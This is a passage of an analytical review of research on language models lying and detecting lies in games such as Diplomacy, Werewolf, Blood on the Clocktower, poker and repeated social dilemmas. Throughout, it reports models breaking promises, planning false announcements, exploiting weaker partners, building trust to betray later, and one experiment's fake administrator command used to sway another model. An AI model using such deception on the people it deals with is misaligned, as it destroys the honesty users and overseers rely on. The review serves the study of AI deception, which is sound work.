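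| Kimi-K2 | 49 | 30 | 62 | 72 | 51 |

The overall figures are a poor guide to which model is more honest, because the models made different kinds of promises. Joint attacks made up 48 percent of Kimi-K2's promises but only 5 percent of Mistral-Small's. If Mistral-Small had made the same mix of promises as Kimi-K2 and broken each type at its own rate, it would have broken about 55 percent of them, a higher share than Kimi-K2 did.

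All four models broke most of their promises of support and joint attack, and kept most of their promises of defence and neutrality. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood which promises would restrict them most. But promises of support and joint attack may also be harder to keep. A player can often stay neutral by doing nothing, and with one set of instructions, Mistral-Small used 59 percent of its orders to keep a unit where it was. Supporting another player requires a correctly written order, and the game rejected 6 to 14 percent of the models' orders in the main benchmark. The second judge also counted a failure to provide promised support as a broken promise.

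The instructions in the paper's preprint, by Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), add to this doubt. When a model writes its orders, it gets a list of ways to support its own units but has to work out how to support another player's. It also relies on its own summary of the negotiations because it doesn't see the full record. It could therefore break a promise because it left the promise out of its summary or couldn't work out the right order.

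The same instructions tell each model to note privately what it has agreed to do and whether it intends to. Comparing these notes with the promises might help separate planned betrayals from mistakes, although a model's intention could have changed before it wrote the note. The second judge saw only the promises and the orders.

The judges weren't entirely consistent either. Three copies of GPT-4o, tested on 50 messages, agreed 84 percent of the time, but their reported agreement score implies that they would have agreed about 68 percent of the time by chance. Copies of one model can also make the same mistake, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that they were right.

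### Skill, opponents and instructions

In this small sample, skill and promise-breaking did not go together. We might expect them to if better players modelled their opponents better and this affected their honesty. Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best benchmark scores of the four models, but the highest and lowest rates of broken promises. Duffy and colleagues also found no clear link between promise-breaking and model size.

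Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that modelling was the cause, because language models also differ in their training, their tactical skill and how they respond to instructions. Instructions alone can greatly change a model's play. When Duffy and colleagues told the small model Devstral-Small to play much more aggressively, it went from winning 3 games in 10 to winning 9 in 10. A model that moves its units more often will probably break more promises of neutrality, even if it is no better at predicting its opponents.

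The opponent also seems to matter. In one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, demanded that Devstral-Small, playing Italy, pull back its armies. Devstral-Small complied, and Kimi-K2 later invaded anyway. In another game, OpenAI's stronger o3, playing Russia, offered Kimi-K2, playing Turkey, a ceasefire in return for Constantinople. Kimi-K2 gave up the city although it could have defended itself, and o3 then moved against Ankara and eventually eliminated Turkey.

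Duffy and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that Kimi-K2 adapts to the strength of its opponents. If so, its model of o3 didn't protect it from a trick much like the one it had used on Italy. But the contrast may have little to do with its opponents, because it comes from two selected games in which Kimi-K2 played different countries in different positions.

Keeping friends may also hold a strong player back. In the benchmark, o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2 when players couldn't send messages, but only 0.65 points more when they could, a difference that could easily be chance. Other players also rated their relationship with o3 more highly. Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relationships made o3 less willing to take territory from its allies. Kimi-K2's broken promises might have helped it keep up, but the betrayal figures don't cover o3, so we can't compare the two.

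One experiment varied the model playing Turkey while Mistral-Small played every other country. The other countries all regarded Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had one round of negotiations to improve its standing. The researchers told it which method to use and ran 20 trials of each. An attempt worked if a country stopped rating Turkey as an enemy. Lies worked 11 percent of the time. Lies and sincere apologies did much better than reasoned arguments or appeals to fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command telling the other player to obey Turkey worked 31 percent of the time.

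Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive speakers, while GPT-4.1 mini had little effect without the fake command. This fits the second view, in which a more capable speaker persuades the same listener more effectively. But the researchers tested only one listener, so we don't know whether a more capable one would have resisted. They also measured how countries rated Turkey rather than whether Turkey gained any territory.

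### Talking more and winning more

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, studied what successful players say. They used a language model to label messages from a large collection of human games by tactic. The eight tactics were discussing moves, sharing information, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, giving personal thoughts, complimenting and reassuring.

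Players who used any of these tactics tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves, at 0.24, which accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in players' gains. Eventual winners also used the tactics more than losers who held the same number of centres.

This doesn't show that the tactics caused the success. Players who used more of them also wrote more. Li and colleagues try to adjust for this, but a player with several allies has more to discuss and a better chance of doing well.

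The study also can't show whether honesty or deception works better, because it counts both sincere and false offers of support as discussing moves. Li and colleagues argue that detailed talk about moves reliably signals cooperation because it is hard to fake, but a liar can describe a detailed plan and then order something else.

Li and colleagues also found that language models use a different mix of tactics from people, and that training the models on human games makes their mix more like people's. This training may make a model sound more like a successful human player, but it doesn't necessarily make its promises more reliable, since people who are about to betray an ally also discuss moves and build rapport.

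## Whether language models get better at deceiving faster than at detecting

A more capable language model should be better at both inventing lies and spotting them. If both skills grow at the same rate, lies between equally capable models should work about as often as before. Lies should work more often if deceiving improves faster, and less often if detecting does. Most of the Diplomacy experiments varied only one side at a time, so we can't tell from them which of these happens.

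### Rating the two skills separately

Hidden-role games can measure both deception and detection, because one team has to lie and the other has to find the liars. In Werewolf, the werewolves know who their teammates are and kill a villager each night. Each day, everyone debates and votes to exile a suspect. The villagers win if they exile all the werewolves, and the werewolves win once they are at least half of the remaining players.

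Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* gives each of seven models one rating as a werewolf and another as a villager. Elo ratings, which come from chess, go up when a player wins and down when it loses, and they change more when the result is surprising. With separate ratings for the two sides, the standard formula is

chance that the liars win = 1 / (1 + 10^((*T* − *D*)/400))

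where *D* is the lying team's rating as liars and *T* is the other team's rating as detectors. If the two ratings are equal, each team wins half the time. Suppose the next generation of models gains 200 points as liars but only 100 as detectors. When two teams of the new model meet, the liars win 64 percent of games.

Whether deception improves faster than detection depends on how much each rating changes from one model to the next. A single model may have a higher rating as a liar than as a detector only because the rules make the liars' job easier.

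In Foaster's test, OpenAI's GPT-5 won 96.7 percent of its games, according to The Decoder. Each pair of models played ten matches, so it won 58 of 60. If GPT-5 played each side 30 times, it must have won at least 28 games as the werewolves and at least 28 as the villagers, so it was much better than its six opponents in both roles. But it didn't play against itself, so we can't tell whether its lies would work on an equally capable model.

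### What an overall rating can hide

*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) reports on newer models playing Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Werewolf. The evil players know each other, and their leader, the Demon, kills someone each night. The good players win if they execute the Demon in a daily vote. Each player also has a role with a special power, and good players can get false information even when nobody is lying to them.

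Patel ranked the models using 386 games in which one model controlled the whole good team and another controlled the whole evil team. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first. It was about 430 Elo points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so it should win about 92 percent of games between them.

That figure combines Astra's win rates as good and as evil. If Astra plays each side equally often, the two rates must average 92 percent, so neither can be below 84. Unless the rules heavily favour one team, Astra must be much better than Opus 4.6 at both lying and detecting lies, but we can't tell from this which skill improved more. Assuming each side wins half the time when Opus 4.6 plays itself, the table shows three ways Astra could reach 92 percent and what the formula predicts in each case when Astra plays itself.

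| Astra's wins as evil against Opus 4.6 | Astra's wins as good against Opus 4.6 | Evil team's wins when Astra plays itself |
|---|---|---|
| 97 percent | 87 percent | 83 percent |
| 92 percent | 92 percent | 50 percent |
| 87 percent | 97 percent | 17 percent |

Every row has the same overall rating, but lying between equals becomes much more successful in the first row and much less successful in the last.

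Blanco (2026), *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, summarises Patel's results on the blog of the hosting company Donweb. It reports that OpenAI's models do better than Anthropic's when playing good because they are more sceptical of isolated evidence, and that the two companies' models lie almost equally well. If that is right, lies should work less well between two teams of OpenAI's best model than between two teams of Anthropic's, since the liars are about equally good and the detectors are better. This supports the first view, that better modelling makes deception less effective. But the account is second-hand, and it compares two companies rather than earlier and later models.

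Blanco also reports that Astra scored 580 points higher than GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March, enough to win 97 percent of their games. By the same reasoning as before, Astra would win at least 94 percent from either side. So both skills seem to have improved a great deal in six months.

Two models with nearly the same overall rating can also have different strengths. On Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard, each pair of models plays mirrored games of Blood on the Clocktower. It rates Kimi K2.6 at 1747 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 1743. Kimi won 76 percent of its games as good and 74 percent as evil, while MiMo won 88 percent as good and only 58 percent as evil. Kimi had played only 34 matches and MiMo only 26, so part of the difference may be chance.

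### How a true accusation can deceive

Patel describes a game in which Astra controlled the evil team and Claude Opus 5.5 controlled the good team. The Demon, an evil player, claimed to be the Investigator, a good player who gets clues about who is evil. One of the Demon's teammates had a power that would still help the evil team after his death, so he suggested that the Demon accuse him. The good team executed him, and a good player with the power to check his role confirmed that he had been evil. The good players then trusted the Demon until the evil team won.

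The Demon lied about its role but truthfully accused a teammate, so checking the accusation made the lie more convincing. A confirmed accusation is good evidence of honesty only if liars rarely sacrifice a teammate this way.

In another game, Opus 5.5 played the evil team and the older Opus 4.6 played the good team. The good team had correctly identified the Demon, but one evil player, the heir, would secretly become the new Demon if the old one died. One of the good players was the Saint, whose execution would make the good team lose at once. The heir joined in accusing the Demon and proposed a deal that if the game continued after the Demon's execution, they would execute the Saint next. The Saint agreed, expecting the game to end. The game continued, and the heir had worked out in advance what the village would conclude from that.

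Both are plays that impressed Patel, so they show what the models can do but not how often they do it. The second also pairs a newer liar with an older listener, so it shows a one-sided advantage.

### When the rules favour the liars

In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) start from the hypothesis that language models' ability to deceive grows faster than their ability to detect deception. They ran 100 eight-player games of Werewolf, each with two werewolves, four ordinary villagers, a seer who could check one player's role each night, and a doctor who could protect one player each night. The werewolves won 70 games, the villagers won 10, and the other 20 ended without a winner.

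This looks like strong evidence that the werewolves were good liars, but the villagers' task is hard even if nobody says anything. Suppose the villagers exile a player at random each day and get no help from the seer or doctor. They have at most three votes before the werewolves win, and two of those votes must hit a werewolf. The chance of this is

(2/7 × 1/5) + (2/7 × 4/5 × 1/3) + (5/7 × 2/5 × 1/3) ≈ 0.23

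The three terms cover the cases where the villagers vote out werewolves on the first two votes, on the first and third, and on the last two. So villagers who guess at random should win about 23 percent of games. The villagers in these games won 10 percent, and would have reached 30 percent if they had won every unfinished game. The results are therefore consistent with villagers who couldn't detect lies at all and werewolves who weren't especially good at telling them.

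The players also judged each other's statements. On average, they flagged 60 percent of the werewolves' statements as deceptive and 54 percent of everyone else's, so they could barely tell the two apart. By the end of the game, the ordinary villagers suspected the werewolves less than they suspected the seer or the doctor. Seers often withheld their findings until they had more evidence, which looked suspicious even though it was honest. Suspicion of them fell once they revealed what they knew.

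The speakers' own labels are also hard to interpret. Villagers labelled 71 percent of their own statements deceptive, almost as many as the werewolves' 76 percent, perhaps because the labels covered omissions as well as false claims. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The abstract gives a total of 7,320 statements and a deception rate of 31 percent of werewolves' turns, but the detailed results cover only 324 statements. These results deserve little weight. They also combine all the games, so they don't show whether deception or detection improves faster as models get better.

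*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports on 1,100 games of Among Us in which the same model, Meta's Llama 3.2, played both the deceivers and the detectors. The crewmates try to finish a set of tasks and vote out the impostors, who try to kill them without being seen. The impostors won more often than the crew, and their advantage grew when there were more of them.

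However, their lies may not have been the reason. The impostors mostly gave vague, hedged answers and rarely said anything outright false. They became more deceptive under pressure, but this wasn't reliably linked to winning. Crews did better when they ejected more players, and the amount they talked made almost no difference. Impostors can also win by killing efficiently, and crews can win just by finishing their tasks, so the result of a game is weak evidence of whether anyone believed a lie. To find out whether deception or detection improves faster, researchers would need to repeat these games with a stronger model playing every part and measure which lies the crewmates believed.

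### When models choose whether to lie

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) presents a hidden-role game in which players choose whether to be liars, whereas most such games assign that role. Researchers can therefore measure how willing a model is to deceive, as well as how well it deceives and how accurately it accuses others.

At the start of each mission, five players secretly choose to cooperate or defect. Defectors learn what everyone chose. In each round, every player secretly plays a card that may help or harm the mission, and the group then sees the cards in shuffled order. A defector earns a bonus if the cooperators don't correctly accuse a defector and the players either play enough harmful cards or vote to end the mission early. Olson and colleagues wrote ten versions of the game with the same rules, set in places such as a hospital, an insurance company and a police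 force. They wanted to avoid familiar games because models may have read strategy guides for them.

A lone defector needs players to put down at least three harmful cards over the mission. By Olson and colleagues' calculation, this happens through bad luck about 9 percent of the time even when all five players cooperate as well as they can. Suppose half of all missions have one defector, who always succeeds in getting three harmful cards played. A cooperator who sees three should put the chance that there is a defector at

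0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.09) ≈ 0.92

But there are four other players, so each has only about a 23 percent chance of being the defector. A correct accusation earns the cooperators 5 points and a false one loses them 5, so an accusation is worthwhile only if it is more likely than not to be right. The cooperators must get the rest of their evidence from the discussion and the cards players pass each other. Even a perfect reasoner might not identify the defector, so low accuracy here wouldn't by itself show that a model is bad at detecting lies.

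Olson and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several mid-sized open models, but left out the strongest ones because of the cost. Every model was willing to defect, hide its intentions and lie, but this doesn't show how quickly models get better at deceiving or at detecting deception. Skill is also harder to measure when a model can choose its role, because a model that defects only when it expects to get away with it may look like a better liar than one that defects every time.

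Olson and colleagues also say that deception is advancing faster than methods of detecting it, but they say this as background, not as a result of the game.

### When only the liar can learn

An agent can become a better liar by learning from experience, even without a new model. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language models competed for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each of the two bidders had a private profile of its abilities, costs and limits. A client, played by GPT-4o, read their public statements and picked a winner. Another copy of GPT-4o, which could see the private profiles, counted the false claims.

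Even when the instructions said nothing about deception, every bidding model lied at least once in at least 84 percent of the sessions with a single round of bids. When the instructions allowed deception, all six models put more lies in their bids, but none of their win rates changed by more than 4 percentage points.

Ying and colleagues then let the agents revise their strategies. Each agent reviewed what it and its opponent had said and what it had earned, drew a lesson, and rewrote its own instructions. When the rules allowed deception, one revision raised the win rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview from 12 percent to 56 percent, and it also lied more often. The agents drifted towards deception even when nobody told them to be deceptive or honest during the revision. Deceptive strategies also worked better than honest ones on new tasks.

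This is good evidence for the second view in cases where only the liar improves. The bidder learned from its results, while the client stayed the same and never found out whether the winner could do the job. A client that knew how often bidders lied could ask for proof, discount unsupported claims or refuse to hire anyone.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no other strategy can displace once it is common. But each agent revised its instructions only once, which is too little to show that deception would remain the best strategy. Deception might stop working if the clients could revise their own instructions after hiring a bidder who couldn't do the work.

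### Do reasoning models gain more as liars?

Milkowski and Weninger cite earlier findings that reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering, often excel at deceiving but lag at detecting deception, as measured by a rating called Deception Elo. If reasoning training improves lying more than detection, lies between equally capable models should succeed more often as this training spreads.

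Other results fit this pattern less well. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, a thesis on the board game Secret Hitler, finds that telling models to reason step by step or giving them an internal memory didn't improve their performance. The win rate of the fascists, who have to hide their roles, was up to 23.2 percent lower. Both methods changed how existing models played, though, so training a model to reason could have a different effect.

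In Ying and colleagues' bidding experiment, GPT-5 won 46 percent of its bids after revising its strategy, while Qwen3-Max-Preview won 56 percent, even though GPT-5 is a reasoning model and Qwen isn't. GPT-5 lied heavily in its bids but gained less from it. In Foaster's hidden-role test, if GPT-5 played both sides equally often, it won at least 93 percent of its games as the villagers, the honest side, so it was not a weak detector compared with the other models.

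These findings can all be true, because the studies measure different things. GPT-5 can beat six weaker models at detecting lies and still be fooled by its own copies. A model can also write denser lies without persuading a client to hire it. If Blanco's account of the Clocktower results is right, the best model there leads its main rivals because it detects lies better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that deception always improves faster than detection. A direct test would have each new generation of models play both sides against their own copies under the same rules. If the lying team's share of wins kept rising from one generation to the next, deception would be improving faster than detection in that game.

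## Whether agents that remember each other become more honest

When agents deal with each other repeatedly, memory could make them more honest or better at lying. If England remembers broken promises, France loses something by breaking them. The deterrence condition rests on this reasoning. But France also remembers which promises England believed, and could use that to lie better. In Sobel's model of credibility, an enemy tells the truth for a while because England will judge it by its record.

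Hidden-role games usually end before players have seen much of each other's behavior. Several experiments from 2026 give language models more to remember, or change what they know about each other.

### Ten rounds of announcements

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play the same game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first writes a private plan of what it intends to do and what it will announce. The agents then announce their choices in turn, and each sees the earlier announcements. After seeing all the announcements, each agent privately chooses what to do, and it doesn't have to do what it announced.

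After each round, the agents learn what everyone did and earned. They rate from 1 to 5 how much they trust each of the others, and add a sentence or two of explanation. They see these ratings again when they plan the next round.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in six games, with 20 groups for each combination. The table shows the percentage of announcements that agents broke in the first and last rounds when all five agents in a group used the same model.

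| Game | Main rule | GPT-5.2 | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Diners order a cheap or expensive dish and split the bill | 90 → 92 | 100 → 21 | 96 → 98 |
| El Farol Bar | Going to the bar pays only if fewer than half go | 46 → 43 | 39 → 27 | 100 → 99 |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Everyone gets nothing if the group catches too many fish | 86 → 71 | 95 → 41 | 31 → 7 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Everyone loses unless somebody volunteers | 10 → 33 | 60 → 58 | 98 → 70 |
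| Public Goods | Players share a pool whether or not they paid into it | 97 → 5 | 100 → 8 | 89 → 90 |
| Weakest Link | The lowest effort determines everyone's reward | 57 → 11 | 0 → 0 | 72 → 10 |

The rate fell by at least 15 percentage points in nine of the 18 combinations and rose by more than 2 points in only one. Claude changed fastest in the Diner's Dilemma, where it broke every announcement in the first round and 6 percent in the second. After that, its rate stayed between 12 and 28 percent. GPT-5.2 broke 90 to 100 percent of its announcements in every round of the same game.

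The only clear rise was in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where GPT-5.2's rate went from 10 percent to a peak of 38 percent. In this game, players who volunteer get 0. Those who don't get 1 each if somebody else volunteers, but lose 5 each if nobody does. Shi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 learned to leave the volunteering to others once they had shown they were willing.

The payoffs don't show that this worked. GPT-5.2's average fell from −0.12 in the first round to −1.53 in the last, which means that nobody volunteered in at least 7 of the 20 groups. Also, only 4.5 percent of the broken announcements in this game matched a private plan to say one thing and do another. In most cases, the agent announced what it had planned and then changed its mind after hearing the others. In the Diner's Dilemma, by contrast, GPT-5.2 had planned nearly all of its broken announcements. (These plans are text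 that the model wrote when asked, so they may not show what actually produced its choice.)

### Honest about being selfish

Claude became more honest in the Diner's Dilemma without becoming more cooperative. In this game, five diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish gives a diner 10 in enjoyment and adds 8 to the bill, while the cheap one gives 5 and adds 2. If all five order the cheap dish, each ends up with 3, and if all five order the expensive one, each ends up with 2. But a diner who switches from cheap to expensive gains 5 in enjoyment and pays only a fifth of the extra 6, for a net gain of 3.8 whatever the others order.

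In the first round, all the Claude agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. They then mostly stopped making the false announcement but kept ordering the expensive dish, and earned 2 a round. The GPT-5.2 agents also ordered the expensive dish and earned 2 a round, but they kept announcing the cheap one.

Reputation could have supported cooperation here. If all five agents were ordering the cheap dish, and would all switch to the expensive one for good once anybody broke its word, a liar would gain 3.8 immediately and lose 1 in every later round. It would come out ahead only with three or fewer rounds left. But these agents never started cooperating, so lying put no cooperation at risk. Their lies also gained nothing, because the others were going to order the expensive dish anyway. The deterrence condition therefore can't explain why Claude became honest and GPT-5.2 didn't.

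The agents also had little reason to think about the future when they started. The first round's instructions don't mention later rounds, and the instructions for later rounds don't give the number remaining. So the high rate of lying in the first round is weak evidence of how agents behave when they know they have a reputation to protect.

The Public Goods game separates honesty from cooperation more clearly. Each player starts with 5 tokens and decides how many to put into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. Claude and GPT-5.2 both went from breaking nearly every announcement to breaking fewer than one in ten. Claude's average earnings rose from 5.00 to 6.07, which implies that each agent was contributing about 2 tokens by the end. GPT-5.2's earnings ended at 5.03, which implies that its agents were contributing almost nothing, even though they now kept most of their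 announcements.

In the Weakest Link game, agents earn the most when they all make the same high effort, so an accurate announcement helps the speaker as well as the listeners. The Claude agents always did what they announced and earned the highest possible payoff in every round.

### A broken announcement that helps everyone

In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama's agents broke 98 percent of their announcements over the ten rounds, but they did so by announcing that they would order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. The rate makes Llama look like the worst liar of the three models, yet its agents earned 2.99 on average, almost the full reward for cooperating and much more than the other two models earned.

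The agents had nearly always planned these false announcements. But each agent gave up 3.8 by ordering the cheap dish and saved each of the other four 1.2. It's hard to see how the announcements helped the agents that made them, so they don't fit the definition of strategic deception. A broken-announcement rate counts them the same way as GPT-5.2's false promises to order the cheap dish.

The trust ratings have a similar problem. The Llama agents rated each other at about 1.1 out of 5, although they cooperated almost perfectly. Claude's average rating rose from 1.0 to 2.9 while its agents kept ordering the selfish dish. The ratings mostly reflected whether agents did what they had said, which is only part of what a partner needs to know.

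### When partners read announcements differently

Shi and colleagues also mixed models within a group. In the Diner's Dilemma, one Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 a round when it announced first, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and the Claude agents averaged 2.62. These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. They widened when Llama announced last, after hearing everyone else.

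The researchers' explanation is that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. When the other agents announce the cheap dish, Llama orders it, while GPT-5.2 and Claude order the expensive one.

This seems plausible for the GPT-5.2 groups, where the GPT agents broke 79 percent of their announcements, but it fits the Claude groups less well. The payoffs imply that the Claude agents ordered the expensive dish almost every time, yet they broke only 14 percent of their announcements, so they must usually have announced that they would order it. Llama still ordered the cheap dish about half the time, and therefore lost more to the mostly honest Claude agents than to the GPT agents, which mostly lied. Its trust in the Claude agents even rose, from an average of 2.1 in the first five rounds to 3.3 in the last five.

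Llama doesn't always lose, either. When two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 and the GPT agents 1.53. The payoffs imply that the GPT agents ordered the cheap dish about nine times in ten, which the explanation doesn't predict.

Partners also affected how honest a model was. GPT-5.2 broke 97 percent of its announcements among copies of itself, but only 21 percent when it announced first in a group with four Claude agents. When Claude announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents, Claude broke 44 percent and the GPT agents 66 percent. All of them still earned 2 a round. A model's honesty with one kind of partner may therefore be a poor guide to its honesty with another.

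The payoff gaps were smaller in most of the other games. In the Diner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates alone directly subsidises the others. In the Weakest Link game, nobody benefits from another player's effort unless everyone makes the same effort.

Standard models of reputation assume that players agree on what counts as keeping a promise and respond when a partner exploits them. The agents here didn't reliably do either, even after ten rounds. They also carried forward only a rating and a short comment about each partner, so agents with a full record might learn more.

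### Notes that help a bluffer

In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) tested the effect of memory in poker, a game where nobody expects honesty. Three copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet played sessions of 100 hands, and in half of the sessions they could keep written notes from one hand to the next. Lin and Hou also varied whether the instructions included strategy advice, and ran five sessions of each of the four combinations.

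The study counted two kinds of bluff. In a simple bluff, the agent raises with a weak hand without considering its opponent. In a targeted bluff, it raises because it predicts that this particular opponent will fold. For example, one agent noted that an opponent called Doyle "folds to aggression on the turn", a late stage of the betting. It then raised three times in a row with a weak hand until its opponent folded.

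| Notes | Poker advice | Hands with a simple bluff | Hands with a targeted bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25.0 percent | 18.2 percent |
| Yes | No | 16.4 percent | 11.6 percent |
| No | Yes | 14.0 percent | 0 |
| No | No | 19.8 percent | 0 |

Agents without notes still bluffed, but the researchers found no bluffs aimed at a particular opponent. Among these experiments, this is the clearest evidence that remembering a partner can help an agent target its deception. Agents with notes made targeted bluffs even though all three players in a session had the same kind of memory, so the targets could study the bluffers too.

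The evidence that the notes were any good is weaker. Lin and Hou checked 56 descriptions of opponents against how those opponents played. Only 55 percent were right about the direction in which the opponent differed from the others, which could easily be chance. The more emphatic descriptions did tend to be of players who stood out more. The gap between the richest and poorest player was about twice as large with notes and advice as with advice alone, but this could also be chance. So the experiment shows that agents chose bluffs to suit their opponents, but not that these bluffs earned more than ordinary ones.

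The researchers also gave the agents different instructions, telling some that they could write notes and prohibiting the others from doing so. The invitation itself may have made agents think about their opponents. The researchers also rated the agents' opponent models from the notes, so agents without notes couldn't provide the same evidence. A fairer comparison would let both groups write about their opponents and then erase one group's notes after each hand.

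### Reliable at low stakes

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides predicted what the other would do, then declared an intention and privately chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models' memory favored recent turns but retained major betrayals, however old.

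The table shows how Claude's actions compared with what it had declared.

| Score of the action | Matched the declaration | Less aggressive than declared | More aggressive than declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84 percent | 13 percent | 3 percent |
| 200 to 500 | 27 percent | 3 percent | 70 percent |
| Above 500 | 40 percent | 0 | 60 percent |

Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy in which Claude built trust while little was at stake and exploited it later. The enemy in Sobel's model behaves similarly. Claude's opponents had the evidence in their memories but didn't adapt to it.

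However, some of this pattern would appear without any strategy. Most of the declarations an agent could make are milder than a very aggressive action, so even if its declarations and actions differed at random, its most aggressive actions would usually exceed what it had declared. The simulation also sometimes replaced an action with a more aggressive one to represent accidents, and the mismatches may include these accidents. Gemini exceeded its declarations at low levels too, so the scale alone doesn't explain Claude's reliability there. But this doesn't show that Claude was reliable in order to deceive later.

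GPT-5.2 changed most when there was a deadline. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models, mostly because it showed restraint and its opponents learned to expect that. It won six of eight games with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it held back for most of 18 turns, often doing less than it had declared. On turn 19, it declared and chose a large nuclear campaign, which a random accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of not following through.

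GPT-5.2's final declaration was true, but its record of restraint misled Gemini. Remembering more of that record might have made Gemini even more confident. Gemini needed to consider whether past restraint was still a good guide with almost no turns left, when GPT-5.2 had little reason to protect its reputation. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 planned this from the start. The deadlines also came with particular crises, so the crisis stories may account for some of the change in GPT-5.2's behavior.

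### When listeners know that somebody knows

Listeners can sometimes get more honesty from knowing one fact about the speaker than from a long record. Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, tested this in a game that agents play only once, so they have no past dealings to remember. Four agents choose among four rooms. Three contain food, and the fourth is a "death room", where an agent loses 1 point. An agent earns 2 points if it has a food room to itself, 1 if it shares with one other agent, and nothing if it shares with two or more. Only one agent knows which room is the death room.

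The informed agent has a reason to keep quiet. If another agent enters the death room, the other three can each have a food room and earn 2. If everybody avoids it, at best two agents earn 2 each and the other two share a room and earn 1 each. Honesty raises the group's total from 5 to 6, but gives the informed agent an even chance of having to share.

Eight models took turns as the informed agent, and they behaved deceptively in 73 percent of games. The rates ranged from 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 percent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Casey and colleagues count both staying silent and steering another agent into the death room as deceptive. Within the two families of models they compared, more capable models weren't less deceptive.

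The researchers then told all four agents that one of them knew which room was the death room, without identifying that agent. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 100 percent to 18 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 90 percent to zero. The researchers think this happened because the other agents started asking who knew, so silence no longer worked. The agents that still deceived had to lie more openly. The number of games with explicit false statements rose from one to 42, and in 39 of these the informed agent denied knowing anything.

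Listeners also became much more willing to believe honest warnings. Before the change, at least one agent entered the death room in 88 percent of the games where the informed agent was honest, often after challenging the warning. Afterwards, this happened in only one of 229 such games. Telling the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal had much less effect. Only Claude Opus 5 became substantially more honest, and it still deceived in 76 percent of games.

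In the original version, honesty hardly hurt the informed agent, because somebody usually entered the death room anyway, but it hurt more when listeners acted on the warnings. In a separate test, the researchers made a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, more honest by altering its internal activity. This cut its deception from 86 percent to none, but the share of games in which it got a food room to itself fell from 80 to 27 percent, partly because the other agents responded faster and could claim a room first. A repeated version of the game would show whether a reputation for good warnings could make up for that loss.

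### The same model with different partners

In So Long Sucker, a game that John Nash and three other theorists designed in 1950, a player eventually has to betray its allies to win, which makes lasting honesty especially difficult. In January 2026, a hobbyist reported on 162 games among language models. When Gemini 3 Flash played against other models, it often offered to look after their chips in what it called an "alliance bank", then kept them. In 16 games between four copies of Gemini, no copy mentioned the bank, and they talked about taking turns fairly instead.

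The hobbyist concluded that Gemini exploits weaker models and cooperates with equals. That would fit the training experiments in which agents learned to cooperate with opponents that could punish them and exploit those that couldn't. But 16 games is a small sample, and Gemini may have dropped the bank for another reason, such as the way its copies opened the conversation. The copies each won about a quarter of the games, but this is weak evidence of fairness, since four equally skilled cheats would also win about a quarter each.

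Longer games didn't expose Gemini's deception either. It won 9 percent of short games (about 17 turns) and 90 percent of long ones (about 54 turns). If its partners had learned from its broken promises, the extra turns should have made its lies less useful. But the long games also used more chips and required more planning, so Gemini might have won them through better tactics. Its opponents may also have been too weak to use what they remembered.
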